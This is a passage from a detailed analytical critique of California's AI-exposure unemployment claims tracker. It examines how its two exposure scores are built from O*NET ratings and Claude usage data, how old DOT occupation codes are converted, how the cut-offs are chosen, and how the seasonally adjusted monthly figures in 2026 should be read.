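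Henseke and colleagues found a similar problem in British job advertisements. At first, vacancies fell more in exposed occupations after 2022 in all nine of their models. When the researchers adjusted for whether each job could be done from home, seven of the nine results reversed. Jobs that a language model can help with can often be done from home, and demand for such jobs has risen and fallen since the pandemic for other reasons. The tracker's comparison of high- and low-exposure claims doesn't adjust for this.

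## The second score: what people use Claude for

The tracker's observed exposure score is based on records of what people ask Claude to do. It comes from *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), the first report in the Anthropic Economic Index, Anthropic's series of studies on the use of its own products. The report sorts a million conversations by the kind of work involved. Unlike the potential score, this one doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of what a language model could do. Its weakness is that it covers one company's customers during one week.

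### From conversations to tasks

The conversations took place on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, between 16 and 23 December 2024. Hyman and colleagues give the dates as December 2024 and January 2025, which fits the Handa study as a whole, but the January data went into other analyses. All the users had free or individual paid accounts, and Anthropic left out business customers, including companies that build Claude into their own software.

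Claude did most of the sorting. A small version of the model first judged whether each conversation might involve an occupational task. Claude then matched the conversation to one of 19,530 tasks in O\*NET. That is too many to fit into a single prompt, so the researchers arranged the tasks in a tree, with 12 broad categories at the top and 474 narrower ones in the middle, and Claude chose the best fit at each level until it reached a single task. To protect privacy, the researchers dropped any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts.

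Handa and colleagues checked 150 of these matches by hand. They judged 95.3% acceptable at the broadest level and 86% at the level of single tasks. The sample came from conversations that users had sent in with feedback, so it may not be typical.

Matches are based on the conversation alone, so someone planning their own meals adds to the total for dietitians. About 23% of the conversations that passed the first screening were unrelated to the user's work. The score also counts asking for an explanation the same as handing over a whole task, although handing over a task seems more likely to replace a worker.

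### From tasks to an occupation's score

To score an occupation, Hyman and colleagues take each task's share of Claude use, divide it by the number of occupations that have the task, and add up the results. If s is a task's share and m is the number of occupations with that task, then for an occupation with n tasks:

observed exposure = s₁/m₁ + s₂/m₂ + … + sₙ/mₙ

Their worked example returns to the online merchant and the gambling cage worker. It supposes that people use Claude only for three tasks.

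| Task | Share of Claude use | Occupations with the task | Online merchant | Cage worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record sales | 60% | 2 | 30% | 30% |
| Execute sales | 30% | 2 | 15% | 15% |
| Log phone calls | 10% | 1 | – | 10% |
| Observed exposure | | | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The cage worker now scores higher than the merchant, although the merchant's potential score was twice as high. The phone log adds 0.10 to the cage worker's score here, though it added nothing to the potential score.

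The merchant's two tasks took up 90% of Claude's use, and the formula credits half of that to the merchant and half to the cage worker. The merchant's 0.45 is therefore a share of Claude's use, not the share of a merchant's work that AI does. The two occupations' scores add up to 1 because they divide a single total. The formula doesn't account for how important a task is, how long it takes or how many people work in the occupation.

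In the real data, the division rarely matters, because 98.6% of tasks belong to only one occupation. However, many O\*NET tasks closely resemble tasks in other occupations, as Handa and colleagues acknowledge. When Claude chooses between two similar tasks, the conversation usually counts toward only one occupation. This may be why statistical assistants account for 3.35% of Claude use, although California employed only about 300 of them in 2021. Most of those conversations presumably came from other people who wanted help with data.

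### What 0.107 means

Most scores are tiny because 100% of Claude use is split among hundreds of occupations. The table shows six of the ten occupations with the highest potential scores.

| Occupation | Potential exposure | Observed exposure (share of Claude use) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 100% | 0.36% |
| Computer programmers | 95.0% | 6.16% |
| Telephone operators | 89.5% | 0.00% |
| Data entry keyers | 89.3% | 0.02% |
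| Statistical assistants | 89.1% | 3.35% |
| Interpreters and translators | 88.0% | 0.62% |

About one in 16 matched conversations involved a programmer's task. This share doesn't measure how much of a programmer's day involves Claude. Mathematicians score far lower, but there are so few of them that they could use Claude all day and still account for a small share of its traffic.

Hyman and colleagues give the cut-off for a high-exposure claim as 0.107, without a unit. It must mean 0.107% of conversations, or slightly more than one in a thousand, because if it were a fraction, the cut-off would be 10.7% and even computer programmers would fall short. If roughly 800 occupations share the total, the average is about 0.125%. Programmers and a few others pull that average up, so an occupation can count as highly exposed with a slightly below-average share of Claude use.

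The tracker's documentation is inconsistent about what the observed score measures. In the main report, Hyman and colleagues describe both scores as roughly the share of an occupation's tasks exposed to AI. The California Policy Lab says in its FAQ that a score of 0.5 means AI could affect about half of a job's tasks. That is a reasonable shorthand for the potential score but wrong for the observed score, which is a relative measure, as correctly described in the technical appendix.

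The mistake can mislead readers of the charts. One graph in the main report plots the average observed score of Bay Area claimants on a scale from 0 to 0.9, and the text describes this score as the average share of tasks that AI can complete. A reader would take 0.5 to mean half of a job's tasks, but it actually means that the claimants' occupations each accounted for half a percent of Claude use on average.

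Hyman and colleagues make a similar mistake in the appendix, where they compare the potential and observed scores and take the lower observed scores as a sign that actual use remains well below its potential. That may be true, but the comparison isn't evidence for it, because the observed scores must add up to 100% across all occupations and would stay small even if everyone used AI for everything.

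A relative score also can't measure general growth in AI use. If people had twice as many conversations of every kind, no occupation's score would change. If only the programmers' conversations doubled, their score would rise to about 11.6%, and the mathematicians' score would fall from 0.36% to 0.34% even though they used Claude as much as before.

### The tilt towards software

Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of the conversations in the Handa study, but they make up only about 4% of US employment. The next largest group, arts, design, entertainment and media, accounted for 10.3%. In February 2026, computer and mathematical tasks still made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, according to the index's March edition (Anthropic, 2026).

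Heavy use by programmers does limited harm to the sorting of claims into groups, because it shrinks every other occupation's share in the same proportion and leaves the ranking of those occupations unchanged. A bigger problem for the ranking is that people outside the software industry may not choose Claude. An accountant who uses ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot all day adds nothing to the score for accountants.

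The tilt matters much more for the tracker's average exposure score. If the tracker scored each occupation separately, one programmer would raise the average as much as 17 mathematicians. The tracker reduces this effect by merging occupations into broader groups before it scores claims, but a fairly small number of extra software claims could still raise the average noticeably.

The observed score also leaves out business customers, so it misses some of the use most likely to replace people. A company that wants AI to answer its customers' questions, for example, would probably connect Claude to its own systems rather than have its staff type into the chat website.

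### When the two scores disagree

Across occupations, the correlation between the two scores is 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none. One score therefore accounts for about 30% of the variation in the other. Hyman and colleagues also tried a version of the observed score that counts the share of an occupation's tasks with any Claude use, and its correlation with the potential score is 0.63. The higher correlation is unsurprising because the potential score is also roughly a share of the occupation's tasks.

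Many occupations have high potential but little recorded use. For example, Eloundou's team rated authorising drug refills as a task that a language model could speed up on its own, but Anthropic had never observed Claude doing it. Legal rules, software requirements or the need for a human check could limit the use of AI for a task like this. The California Policy Lab suggests more generally that employers may have decided against AI or that it may not suit the setting.

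But an occupation's score can understate its use of AI. Telephone operators may score zero because there are few of them, because they use another product, or because their employers automated the work with a system that Anthropic's chat records don't cover. In each case, the score would look the same as that of an occupation AI has barely affected.

The scores disagree in the other direction less often, at least for individual tasks. Over the index's first four reports, 68% of Claude use was for tasks with the top potential rating of 1, and only 3% was for tasks rated 0.

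### The March 2026 measure

Anthropic has since published a measure that does describe a share of the job. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combine the potential ratings with records of actual use. They also call their measure "observed exposure", so it is easy to confuse with the tracker's score.

A task counts as covered if a language model could in theory speed it up and Claude's traffic shows enough work-related use for it. Automated use gets full weight, and use in which a person works alongside Claude gets half. The occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each. Suppose clerks spend 40% of their time on a task people hand over to Claude entirely, 20% on one people do together with Claude, and the rest on tasks with no recorded use. Their occupation would score 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.5.

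The new measure includes business use, and these changes make some occupations look very different. Data entry keyers account for 0.02% of Claude use in the tracker's score, but their 67% coverage in the March measure puts them among the ten most exposed occupations. Programmers rank first, with 75% coverage, and customer service representatives rank second, largely because of traffic from companies' own systems. For computer and mathematical occupations overall, Anthropic puts coverage at 33%, compared with a potential of 94%. These two figures are in comparable units, so they support the claim that use lags behind potential.

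Hyman and colleagues repeated their statewide analysis with the March measure and again found no break in the trend for any exposure group. The main report describes its results as unchanged, but the check in the appendix covers only the statewide result, not the increases among graduates and Bay Area workers.

The check also offers limited reassurance. The March measure isn't independent of the tracker's two scores, because it uses the same potential ratings and the same company's records. And a poor measure could easily reproduce a finding of no difference between groups. If someone assigned occupations to the groups at random, claims from the groups would also tend to move together.

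The cut-off for high exposure in this check is 0.096, which is close to 0.107 but means something different. The March measure is a share of the job, so 0.096 almost certainly means 9.6% coverage. Some claimants in the high group would therefore have come from jobs where AI use covered only about a tenth of the work. Massenkoff and McCrory themselves ask whether anyone should expect employment to change at 10% coverage.

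### Newer editions of the index

The tracker still uses the first release of the index, from February 2025. Anthropic has published several since then, including a regular edition that PPC Land dates to 24 March 2026 and that is separate from Massenkoff and McCrory's paper. The newest is the June 2026 edition. Anthropic says it last updated its index page on 26 June, the day after the tracker launched.

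For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) replaced its one-week samples with continuous sampling and acknowledged that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. Much of Claude's work now consists of long tasks done with little supervision. The company also surveyed about 9,700 users. Those in occupations with higher potential scores or higher scores on the March measure tended to report that AI could do more of their work. The survey supports both measures only modestly, because all the respondents used Claude and about 30% worked in computing.

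The California Policy Lab says an advantage of the observed score is that it can be updated, but replacing the old chat data with newer chats could make it worse. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the traffic from software that connects to Claude directly. Anthropic expects the affected jobs to change sooner as a result of this shift. A score built only from chats would show programmers becoming less exposed while AI was taking on their work in a more automated form. An update would also have to include the traffic from connected software, as the March measure does.

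### Scores from companies that sell AI

OpenAI and Anthropic both have a stake in how the public sees AI's effect on jobs, and OpenAI researchers helped create the potential score. High exposure scores make the companies' products look capable, while low ones might reassure lawmakers. Much of the measurement also relied on the two companies' models.

Outsiders can check much of the work. Handa and colleagues published their method, including the prompts they gave Claude, and Anthropic's *EconomicIndex* (2025) provides data files from the project for download. Outsiders can recalculate the occupation scores from the published task shares. But the conversations are private, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the matching or confirm that 86% of the matches were acceptable.

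Outsiders can also compare the results with those from other scores. *AI and Jobs* (2025), by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US think tank, used five exposure measures from four research papers and found similar labour market results with all of them. This makes it less likely that one company's choices drive the national results, although measures that agree can share the same faults.

Massenkoff and McCrory compared coverage with the US government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected job growth was 0.6 points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of coverage. The potential score alone showed no such relationship. The connection with coverage was slight, and the projections don't measure actual job growth.

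No one has run a comparable test on California's unemployment claims. Every exposure measure that Hyman and colleagues use relies on the ratings that OpenAI researchers helped develop, on Anthropic's records, or on both. The lab could answer the objection more directly by sorting the same claims with a score that no AI company helped make.

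## Matching scores to claims and forming the three groups

Both exposure scores are assigned to occupations in the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), the current federal system. But California's claims records use three-digit codes from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles (DOT), which the US Department of Labor last revised in 1991. The California Policy Lab must therefore convert between the two systems before it can score claims, and the conversion gives some very different jobs the same score.

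### An occupation list from 1991

The government created the dictionary in the 1930s to help public employment offices match workers with openings, according to the introduction to the Department of Labor's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* (1991). Much of the 1991 edition's content is older than its date, because analysts did about 75,000 on-site job studies for the 1977 edition, starting in 1965, and the 1991 revision concentrated on selected industries. O\*NET has since replaced the dictionary, and the agency that produced it no longer supports it, according to the Department of Labor's *Status of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Classifying jobs*, federal statistical agencies have had to use the SOC since 2000. That rule doesn't apply to a state's unemployment records.

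A full DOT code has nine digits and identifies one of more than 12,000 job titles. The lab has only the first three digits, which identify one of the Department of Labor's 564 occupational groups. Some groups are oddly narrow. In the list of *Occupational Categories, Divisions, and Groups*, hosiery knitters (684) and bootblacks (366) each have their own code, while systems analysis and programming share one (030). The technical writer from Long Beach would probably come under 131, for writers of all kinds. Someone who ran a company's social media accounts would have to choose an entry that predates social media, unless EDD has added newer titles to its menu.

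Hyman and colleagues describe the conversion in their technical appendix. They first put both scores on the 2010 version of the SOC, which takes an extra step for the potential score because its creators published it on the 2018 version. They then use an O\*NET table to find the SOC occupations that correspond to each three-digit code. The code's score is the average for those occupations, with each one counting in proportion to the number of people it employed in California in May 2021. If e is an occupation's employment and x is its exposure score, then for a code with n linked occupations:

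code's exposure = (e₁x₁ + e₂x₂ + … + eₙxₙ) ÷ (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)

The researchers reason that a claimant with a given code most likely comes from the linked occupation with the most workers. Ideally they would weight by the number of workers under each old code, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that those counts no longer exist.

### Sixteen occupations under one code

The appendix uses code 219, "computing and account-recording occupations", as a worked example. The text gives fifteen linked occupations, but the table lists sixteen. The six largest account for about 85% of the employment.

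| Occupation linked to code 219 | Potential exposure | Employed in California, May 2021 | Share of employment | Share × exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 0.576 | 274,700 | 20.7% | 0.119 |
| Stock clerks and order fillers | 0.182 | 261,130 | 19.7% | 0.036 |
| Secretaries (general) | 0.644 | 172,560 | 13.0% | 0.084 |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 0.802 | 170,580 | 12.9% | 0.103 |
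| Supervisors of office staff | 0.490 | 153,650 | 11.6% | 0.057 |
| Shipping, receiving and traffic clerks | 0.500 | 87,880 | 6.6% | 0.033 |
| Ten others, from tax preparers to umpires | 0.655 (average) | 204,450 | 15.4% | 0.101 |
| Code 219 | | 1,324,950 | 100% | 0.533 |

A claim counts as high-exposure if its potential score is 0.49 or above. Every claim under code 219 gets 0.533 and is therefore high-exposure, whether it comes from a bookkeeper (whose occupation scores 0.802) or a stock clerk (0.182). If scored by their own occupations, stock clerks, weighers and umpires would be in the moderate group. Together, these three occupations make up about a fifth of the employment in the table. Supervisors of office staff, with more than 150,000 jobs, score exactly 0.49.

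An actual stock clerk may well be classified under code 222 instead of 219. Code 222 covers people who receive, store and ship goods, and the Department of Labor reserves it for work in direct contact with the goods. Jobs that only involve keeping records belong under the clerical codes, which is why code 219 includes a "stock control clerk" who compiles inventory and ordering data. If code 222 were linked only to shipping clerks and stock clerks, its score would be about 0.26, in the moderate group. Two people from the same warehouse could then be placed in different exposure groups because they chose different menu options. Bookkeepers also have their own code, 210. Code 219 is officially for jobs the neighbouring codes don't cover.

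This shows a weakness in the weights. All 261,130 of the state's stock clerks count towards the average for code 219, although most presumably handle goods and fit better under 222. The stock clerks who belong under 219 work with records, so a language model could probably do more for them than their score of 0.182 implies. Without any stock clerks, the code would score 0.62. Its place in the high group is still fairly secure, because California would need about 448,000 stock clerks to pull the average down to 0.49 if the other figures stayed the same.

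As a useful side effect, weighting by employment almost removes one of the stranger results in the Claude data from the observed score for code 219. Statistical assistants have a very high observed score for such a tiny occupation, but they hold so few of the jobs linked to the code that they add less than 0.001 to its score.

### How mixing shrinks a real difference

Wrong or overly broad codes put some claims in the wrong exposure group. In an invented example, 1,000 people from exposed jobs and 1,000 from other jobs file claims each month, and one in five claims from each set of jobs ends up in the wrong group. Employers then start replacing people with AI, and claims from exposed jobs rise by 20% while the rest stay flat.

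| Invented monthly claims | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs, true number | 1,000 | 1,200 | +20% |
| Other jobs, true number | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |
| Recorded as exposed | 1,000 | 1,160 | +16% |
| Recorded as other | 1,000 | 1,040 | +4% |

The exposed group now contains 960 of its own 1,200 claims and 200 that belong in the other group. The other group includes 240 claims from exposed jobs, so it seems to be rising too. The measured gap is 12 percentage points, although the true gap is 20. It would be 4 points if two in five claims were in the wrong group, and zero if half were.

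A 12-point gap would still be easy to see, but a smaller effect might not be. If one claim in five were in the wrong group, a true rise of 5% would produce a gap of 3 points. In July 2026, claims rated high-exposure by the observed score rose 3.1% in a month, and the California Policy Lab described the change as within the normal range. Nobody knows the tracker's actual error rate, because EDD doesn't check the occupations that people choose.

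Mixing can also produce a false alarm. If a retailer closed its warehouses and some of the stock clerks chose code 219, high-exposure claims would rise even though AI had nothing to do with the closures. Readers couldn't trace the increase to code 219 because the dashboard shows exposure groups but not the codes inside them.

### The cut-offs

Each claim goes into one of three groups according to its code's score. The cut-offs are the same on the lab's site and on the California Employment Development Department's page, and they did not change between the June report and the October update.

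| Group | Potential score | Share of 2023–25 claims | Observed score | Share of 2023–25 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.49 or more | 30.3% | 0.107 or more | 38% |
| Moderate | 0.12 to 0.48 | 39.6% | 0.011 to 0.106 | 49% |
| Low | below 0.12 | 30.2% | below 0.011 | 13% |

The two scores can put the same person in different groups. Telephone operators, for example, have their own DOT code, 235. If no other occupation feeds into that code, a laid-off operator counts as high-exposure on the potential score and low-exposure on the observed one. The "high" group on the dashboard therefore includes partly different people depending on which score the user selects.

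A monitor needs fixed cut-offs because if the lab re-ranked the claims every month and called the top quarter "high", that group would always contain about a quarter of the claims, whatever happened to exposed workers. With fixed cut-offs, the high group's share on the potential score rose from 27.8% of claims in 2017–19 to 30.3% in 2023–25, according to Hyman and colleagues.

### The top 25% of what?

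The high group is officially the "top 25%", but it holds more than a quarter of claims on both scores. The documents also differ on what the California Policy Lab ranked. The main report and both websites refer to the top 25% of scores, which is ambiguous. The lab's FAQ refers to the top 25% of occupations, while in the appendix, Hyman and colleagues write that they used the top 25% of claims.

The published shares are hard to reconcile with a ranking of claims. No more than a quarter of claims can score below the 25th percentile, but 30.2% of the 2023–25 claims are in the low group on the potential score. Ties could make the top group larger than a quarter, because all claims under one code have the same score and fall in the same group, but they can't do this to the low group. The lab may have ranked claims from another period, though not 2017–19, when the low group was even larger, at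 31.1%.

A ranking of occupations fits better, since a quarter of the occupations can account for any share of the claims. The appendix gives the cut-off for the top 1% as 0.89, which also suggests that the lab ranked modern occupations before converting them to the old codes. The SOC has a little over 800 occupations, so its top 1% would be about eight. Nine have a potential score of at least 0.89, and the tenth scores 0.88, so the cut-off is roughly where such a ranking would put it. This isn't proof, because some old codes match a single modern occupation and a different ranking could give the same cut-off.

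If that is what the lab did, the "top 25%" group is not the top quarter of either the claims or the old codes. Averaging pulls the old codes' scores towards the middle, so probably fewer than a quarter of those codes reach the cut-off.

It would also help explain why the groups on the observed score are so uneven. Occupations with many workers tend to score higher on it because they generate more conversations, and they also tend to generate more unemployment claims. The top quarter of occupations would then hold 38% of claims and the bottom quarter only 13%. On the potential score, larger occupations don't tend to score higher, and the high and low groups are almost equal.

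The appendix shows the full calculation for only one code. A list of all the codes with their scores and numbers of claims would show what the lab ranked and how much of the high group comes from catch-all codes like 219. Either kind of ranking makes the cut-off relative, so 0.49 has no special meaning as a level of exposure.

### Stricter cut-offs

To test whether the choice of cut-off affects the trend, Hyman and colleagues narrowed the high group by raising the potential cut-off from 0.49 to 0.58 (the "top 10%"), 0.67 (the "top 5%") and 0.89 (the "top 1%"). They charted statewide claims in each group from January 2022 to May 2026, with November 2022 set to 100. The narrower groups had sharper spikes but followed the same general course. The researchers conclude that the trend is not sensitive to the cut-off.

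The result is reassuring about code 219 in particular. Its score of 0.533 puts it in the main high group but below all three stricter cut-offs, which therefore exclude its bookkeepers, office clerks and stray stock clerks. If this mixed code had been masking a steep rise among more exposed workers, the rise should have appeared once the code was removed.

The spikes are harder to interpret. Workers with more exposure may have lost jobs in sharper bursts, but smaller groups also fluctuate more because one large layoff can move the total. The group at 0.89 must be tiny, because a code can average that much only if at least one of its occupations scores that high, and only nine occupations do.

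The published check changes the cut-off but not the conversion. At a cut-off of 0.58, a bookkeeper under code 219 leaves the high group along with the stock clerk, even though her own score is 0.802, so the stricter cut-off removes some of the people it should keep. Changing the employment weights would test the conversion more directly. For example, if all sixteen occupations counted equally, code 219 would score 0.589 and stay in the top 10%. The check also covers only the potential score, so it doesn't show whether the observed groups, which split the claims much less evenly, would hold up as well.

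## Statewide claims from exposed occupations, month by month

Statewide claims from high-exposure occupations have not surged since ChatGPT came out. The California Policy Lab smooths and adjusts the counts before publishing its monthly figures, which affects how soon a real change would show up and how much a small change means.

### Averages, shares and indexes

The three-month moving average is the mean of the latest month and the two before it. In the invented example below, high-exposure claims are 50,000 a month until month 2, when they rise by 9,000. In one case the increase lasts one month, and in the other it continues.

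| Invented data | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-month jump: claims | 50,000 | 59,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| One-month jump: average | 50,000 | 53,000 | 53,000 | 53,000 | 50,000 |
| Lasting jump: claims | 50,000 | 59,000 | 59,000 | 59,000 | 59,000 |
| Lasting jump: average | 50,000 | 53,000 | 56,000 | 59,000 | 59,000 |

In both cases, the average rises by only 3,000 in month 2. A lasting jump takes three months to show up in full, and a one-month jump stays in the average for two months after it ends.

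Each new average drops the oldest month and adds the newest, so it changes by a third of the difference between those two:

change in average = (newest month − month dropped) ÷ 3

The average can therefore fall in a month when claims rose, if the month that dropped out was higher still.

The dashboard also shows the share of all claims that come from high-exposure occupations. A recession that raises claims by the same proportion in every occupation leaves this share unchanged, so the share is better than the count for detecting changes specific to exposed jobs. But it also moves when claims from other occupations change. If 50,000 of 165,000 claims are high-exposure, the share is 30.3%. If construction then picks up and low-exposure claims fall by 10,000, the share rises to 32.3%, even though high-exposure claims are still at 50,000.

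The average exposure score is the mean score of everyone who filed. It has the same weakness, but it reflects changes within the groups. If claimants from jobs scoring 0.8 replace claimants from jobs scoring 0.5, the average rises while the high-exposure share stays the same.

Indexing claims to 100 in November 2022 puts large and small groups on one chart, but it doesn't show how many people are involved, and a low base makes every later month look high. The base in Hyman and colleagues' charts is a three-month average covering September to November 2022. The charts don't appear to be seasonally adjusted, so a summer reading also includes the usual difference between summer and autumn.

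### The finding at launch

For the June report, Hyman and colleagues charted claims from the three exposure groups from January 2019 to May 2026, leaving out the pandemic months. The lines moved roughly in parallel before and after November 2022. High-exposure claims rose in mid-2022 and again in mid-2023, but the researchers consider both increases normal for the season. Results were similar with the observed score.

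The researchers describe this as no evidence of a surge in AI-related layoffs, which is a fair reading. In one heading they go further and write that there is no evidence of "rising" claims from exposed occupations, but in the text below it they report a "slight statewide rise", which they trace to larger increases in certain groups, such as college graduates. They also judged the lines by eye, on a chart that runs from 40,000 to 110,000 claims. The parallel lines make a large effect unlikely, but an extra thousand or two claims a month would be hard to see.

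### A higher share and a missing test

On the potential score, the high-exposure share of claims rose from 27.8% in 2017–19 to 30.3% in 2023–25, while the moderate group's share fell slightly more than the low group's. There were about 89 high-exposure claims for every 100 low-exposure claims in the earlier period and about 100 in the later one.

The increase of 2.5 percentage points amounts to roughly 4,700 initial claims a month at 2025 volumes. EDD's *Quick Statistics* lists 1,681,530 initial claims for the first nine months of that year, or about 187,000 a month.

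Hyman and colleagues say that the share has had no statistically significant increase, but neither the report nor its technical appendix gives a standard error, confidence interval or p-value for the change. The closest thing to a test is a set of models in the appendix that compare each month's difference in claims between two groups with the difference in November 2022, but these models don't analyse the share. The researchers also explain that the models can't produce conventional standard errors because they have only one number per group per month.

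Whether a 2.5-point gap between two three-year averages is statistically significant depends on how much the share normally varies from year to year. The tracker counts nearly all claims, and with millions in each period, random variation between individual claimants would barely move the share. If each year were independent of the last, the gap would pass the usual 5% test if yearly shares had a standard deviation of one point, but fail if it were two points. The public spreadsheet goes back to January 2017, so anyone could work out which figure is closer.

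Even a significant result wouldn't be evidence of an AI effect, because the share isn't adjusted for how many people work in each group. It would rise if California had more office workers than before. The timing doesn't suggest a steadily growing effect either. The high-exposure share in 2022 was similar to its pre-pandemic level, and it has been fairly stable since then within most industries, except for a few where it rose between 2022 and 2023.

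### The updates from July to October

The California Policy Lab gives the latest three-month average in each monthly note, along with the previous one for comparison.

| Data month (2026) | Scheduled release | Potential score | Change | Observed score | Change | Seasonally adjusted averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 13 August | 52,300 → 52,800 | +1.0% | 70,300 → 72,500 | +3.1% | Apparently not |
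| August | 17 September | 52,800 → 52,200 | −1.2% | 72,500 → 71,800 | −1.0% | Apparently not |
| September | 15 October | 52,200 → 49,900 | −4.4% | 71,800 → 65,300 | −9.1% | No |
| October | 12 November | 50,500 → 49,800 | −1.3% | 65,800 → 64,500 | −2.0% | Yes |

The September note opens with a "modest increase" in seasonally adjusted high-exposure claims, then reports that the averages fell by 4.4% and 9.1%. These figures seem contradictory because the averages are not seasonally adjusted, according to two footnotes.

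Seasonal adjustment estimates how far a given month usually sits above or below the underlying level and removes that difference, most commonly by dividing the count by a seasonal factor. Suppose August is normally an average month, with a factor of 1, and September normally runs 12% low, with a factor of 0.88. If claims fall from 52,000 in August to 47,000 in September, the adjusted figure rises from 52,000 to about 53,400 (47,000 ÷ 0.88), because claims fell by less than they usually do. The Census Bureau's *Seasonal Adjustment Questions and Answers* describes it as common for adjusted and unadjusted figures to move in different directions.

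Most of the seasonal effect in the tracker probably came from June, which tends to be a busy month for claims of all kinds. September's average replaced June's claims with September's, so the formula above puts September's claims about 6,900 below June's on the potential score and 19,500 below on the observed score. EDD publishes the number of initial claims it processes in one sample week each month. The 2026 figures come from three EDD releases: *Unemployment Rate Holds Steady at 5.3%* (2026), *This month marks the lowest unemployment rate since May of 2024* (2026) and the July release. The 2025 figures are calculated from the yearly changes in the same releases.

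| Sample week in | 2025 | 2026 | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 41,236 | 36,270 | −12.0% |
| June | 46,629 | 43,946 | −5.8% |
| July | 41,860 | 37,990 | −9.2% |

Claims jumped in June and fell back in July in both years. The end of the school year is a likely reason, and it could also explain why the observed average fell twice as fast as the potential one in September. Among 20 industries, education has the second-highest share of high-exposure claims on the observed score but only about the tenth-highest on the potential score. Laid-off school staff would therefore raise the observed count more than the potential count in June, and the observed count would then fall more afterwards.

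In its September note, the lab doesn't say that the "modest increase" refers to a three-month average, so it may have compared September alone with August alone.

### Why the monthly figures don't join up

Each note from July to September starts with the number that ended the previous one. September's averages are explicitly unadjusted and start with August's 52,200, so the July and August averages must be unadjusted too. However, the August note introduces them with a sentence about seasonally adjusted claims.

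October's figure is not directly comparable with earlier months' because the lab switched from unadjusted to adjusted averages. The September and October notes give 49,900 and 49,800 claims, a fall of 100, but the like-for-like fall was about 700. On the observed score, the same comparison gives a fall of 800 instead of 1,300. The difference between June's 52,300 and October's 49,800 is an equally poor measure of the trend for the same reason.

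The October note compares three-month averages, and October replaced July in the calculation. A fall of 700 in the average therefore means that October's adjusted claims were about 2,100 below July's. On the observed score, they were about 3,900 below. The averages don't show whether claims fell between September and October.

October's figure is also harder to interpret because August to October had 14 week-ending Saturdays, while July to September had 13. The extra week is enough to raise an unadjusted average by about 8%. The Census Bureau's adjustments remove such calendar effects when they are large enough to measure, but the California Policy Lab hasn't described its method. If the lab ignored the extra week, the reported fall of 1.3% would mean that the weekly pace of claims fell by more than 8%. Such a sudden drop seems unlikely, so the lab's method probably allows for the extra week.

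The adjusted numbers will change again because the seasonal factor for September 2026 depends partly on data from September 2027, and statisticians revise the factors as later data arrive. Late and amended claims have mattered less so far. They did not change any of the averages, rounded to the nearest hundred, that the lab carried over from one note to the next between July and September.

### When the next figures arrive

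The lab will publish the November data on 17 December 2026 and the December data on 14 January 2027. The scheduled releases come between 12 and 24 days after the month ends. This is fast for labour market data, but the averaging adds to the delay. If there were 9,000 extra high-exposure claims each month starting in November, the average would be 3,000 higher in the 17 December release and 6,000 higher in the 14 January release. The full 9,000 would appear in the January data, for which the lab has not yet scheduled a release.

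The December release will also need careful reading. Claims usually rise as winter approaches, so an unadjusted increase in the tracker this November would not be surprising. In 2025, the sample-week count rose 28%, from 41,831 in October to 53,551 in November, according to EDD's *State's Unemployment Rate Edged Down to 5.5%*.

Industry data take much longer to be published. The report released with the tracker in June 2026 had industry figures only up to the second quarter of 2025, almost a year earlier, probably because that information comes from employers. If the lag stays that long, a wave of layoffs at software companies this winter could raise the statewide total by January but not appear in the industry charts until late 2027.

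### No level that counts as a warning

The California Policy Lab's FAQ calls the tracker an early warning system, but none of the published documents gives a level that would trigger a warning. All four monthly notes describe the latest change as within "the range of recent historical fluctuations". They don't say what that range is, how many years it covers or whether it applies to the adjusted or unadjusted series.

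Ben Hyman, the report's lead author, told Route Fifty that the tracker helps policymakers understand what is changing and make informed decisions as more evidence comes in. That leaves the decision to judgement, which is reasonable for a new tool with a short record. But the lab could call a 5% rise ordinary one month and worrying the next, and outsiders would have no rule to check it against.

A good rule would be hard to write. It would have to use adjusted figures, because the unadjusted observed average moved 9.1% in September, probably mostly for seasonal reasons. A lasting increase of 9,000 claims a month would raise the potential average by only about 6% in its first month. The rule would also have to allow for the number of series on the dashboard. Suppose the lab flagged any regional change large enough that chance alone would produce it only one month in 20. If the 14 regions moved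 independently, the chance of at least one false alarm in any given month would be 51%.

### The wider job market

The tracker's quiet months came while California's job market was improving by most measures. EDD's *News and Announcements* gives an unemployment rate of 5.3% in May 2026, 5.2% in June and 5.1% from July to September. The rate fell to 5.0% in October, according to Newsroom America's *California Added 148,700 Jobs in 2026 as Unemployment Fell* (2026), which reports on a press release from the governor's office. The article reports 11 straight months of decline, but EDD's figures show no change in August or September. The rate was 5.6% in September 2025, according to EDD's *Nonfarm Jobs Decreased by 4,500* (2025).

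Payrolls were less steady. The state lost 20,500 jobs in July and 9,300 in September, but October was strong. Professional and business services added 11,600 jobs that month, and the information sector added 1,900. Both sectors employ many people in exposed occupations, although a sector can gain jobs overall while some of its companies lay people off.

Initial claims of all kinds were below their 2025 levels in the May, June and July sample weeks. Layoffs were low nationally too. US claims fell to 194,000 in a mid-October week, the fewest in three months, according to ABC News' *US jobless claims fell to 194,000 last week, lowest since July* (2026).

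The small declines in high-exposure claims since the summer may therefore reflect the economy more than AI. When claims are falling overall, a steady high-exposure count can be a bad sign. If total claims fell by 9% over a year and high-exposure claims stayed the same, the high-exposure share would rise from 30.3% to 33.3%, a bigger increase than the one between 2017–19 and 2023–25. The lab's monthly notes report only the counts, so a reader would have to open the dashboard to notice the rise in share.

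## Groups in which claims rose, and whether AI is the cause

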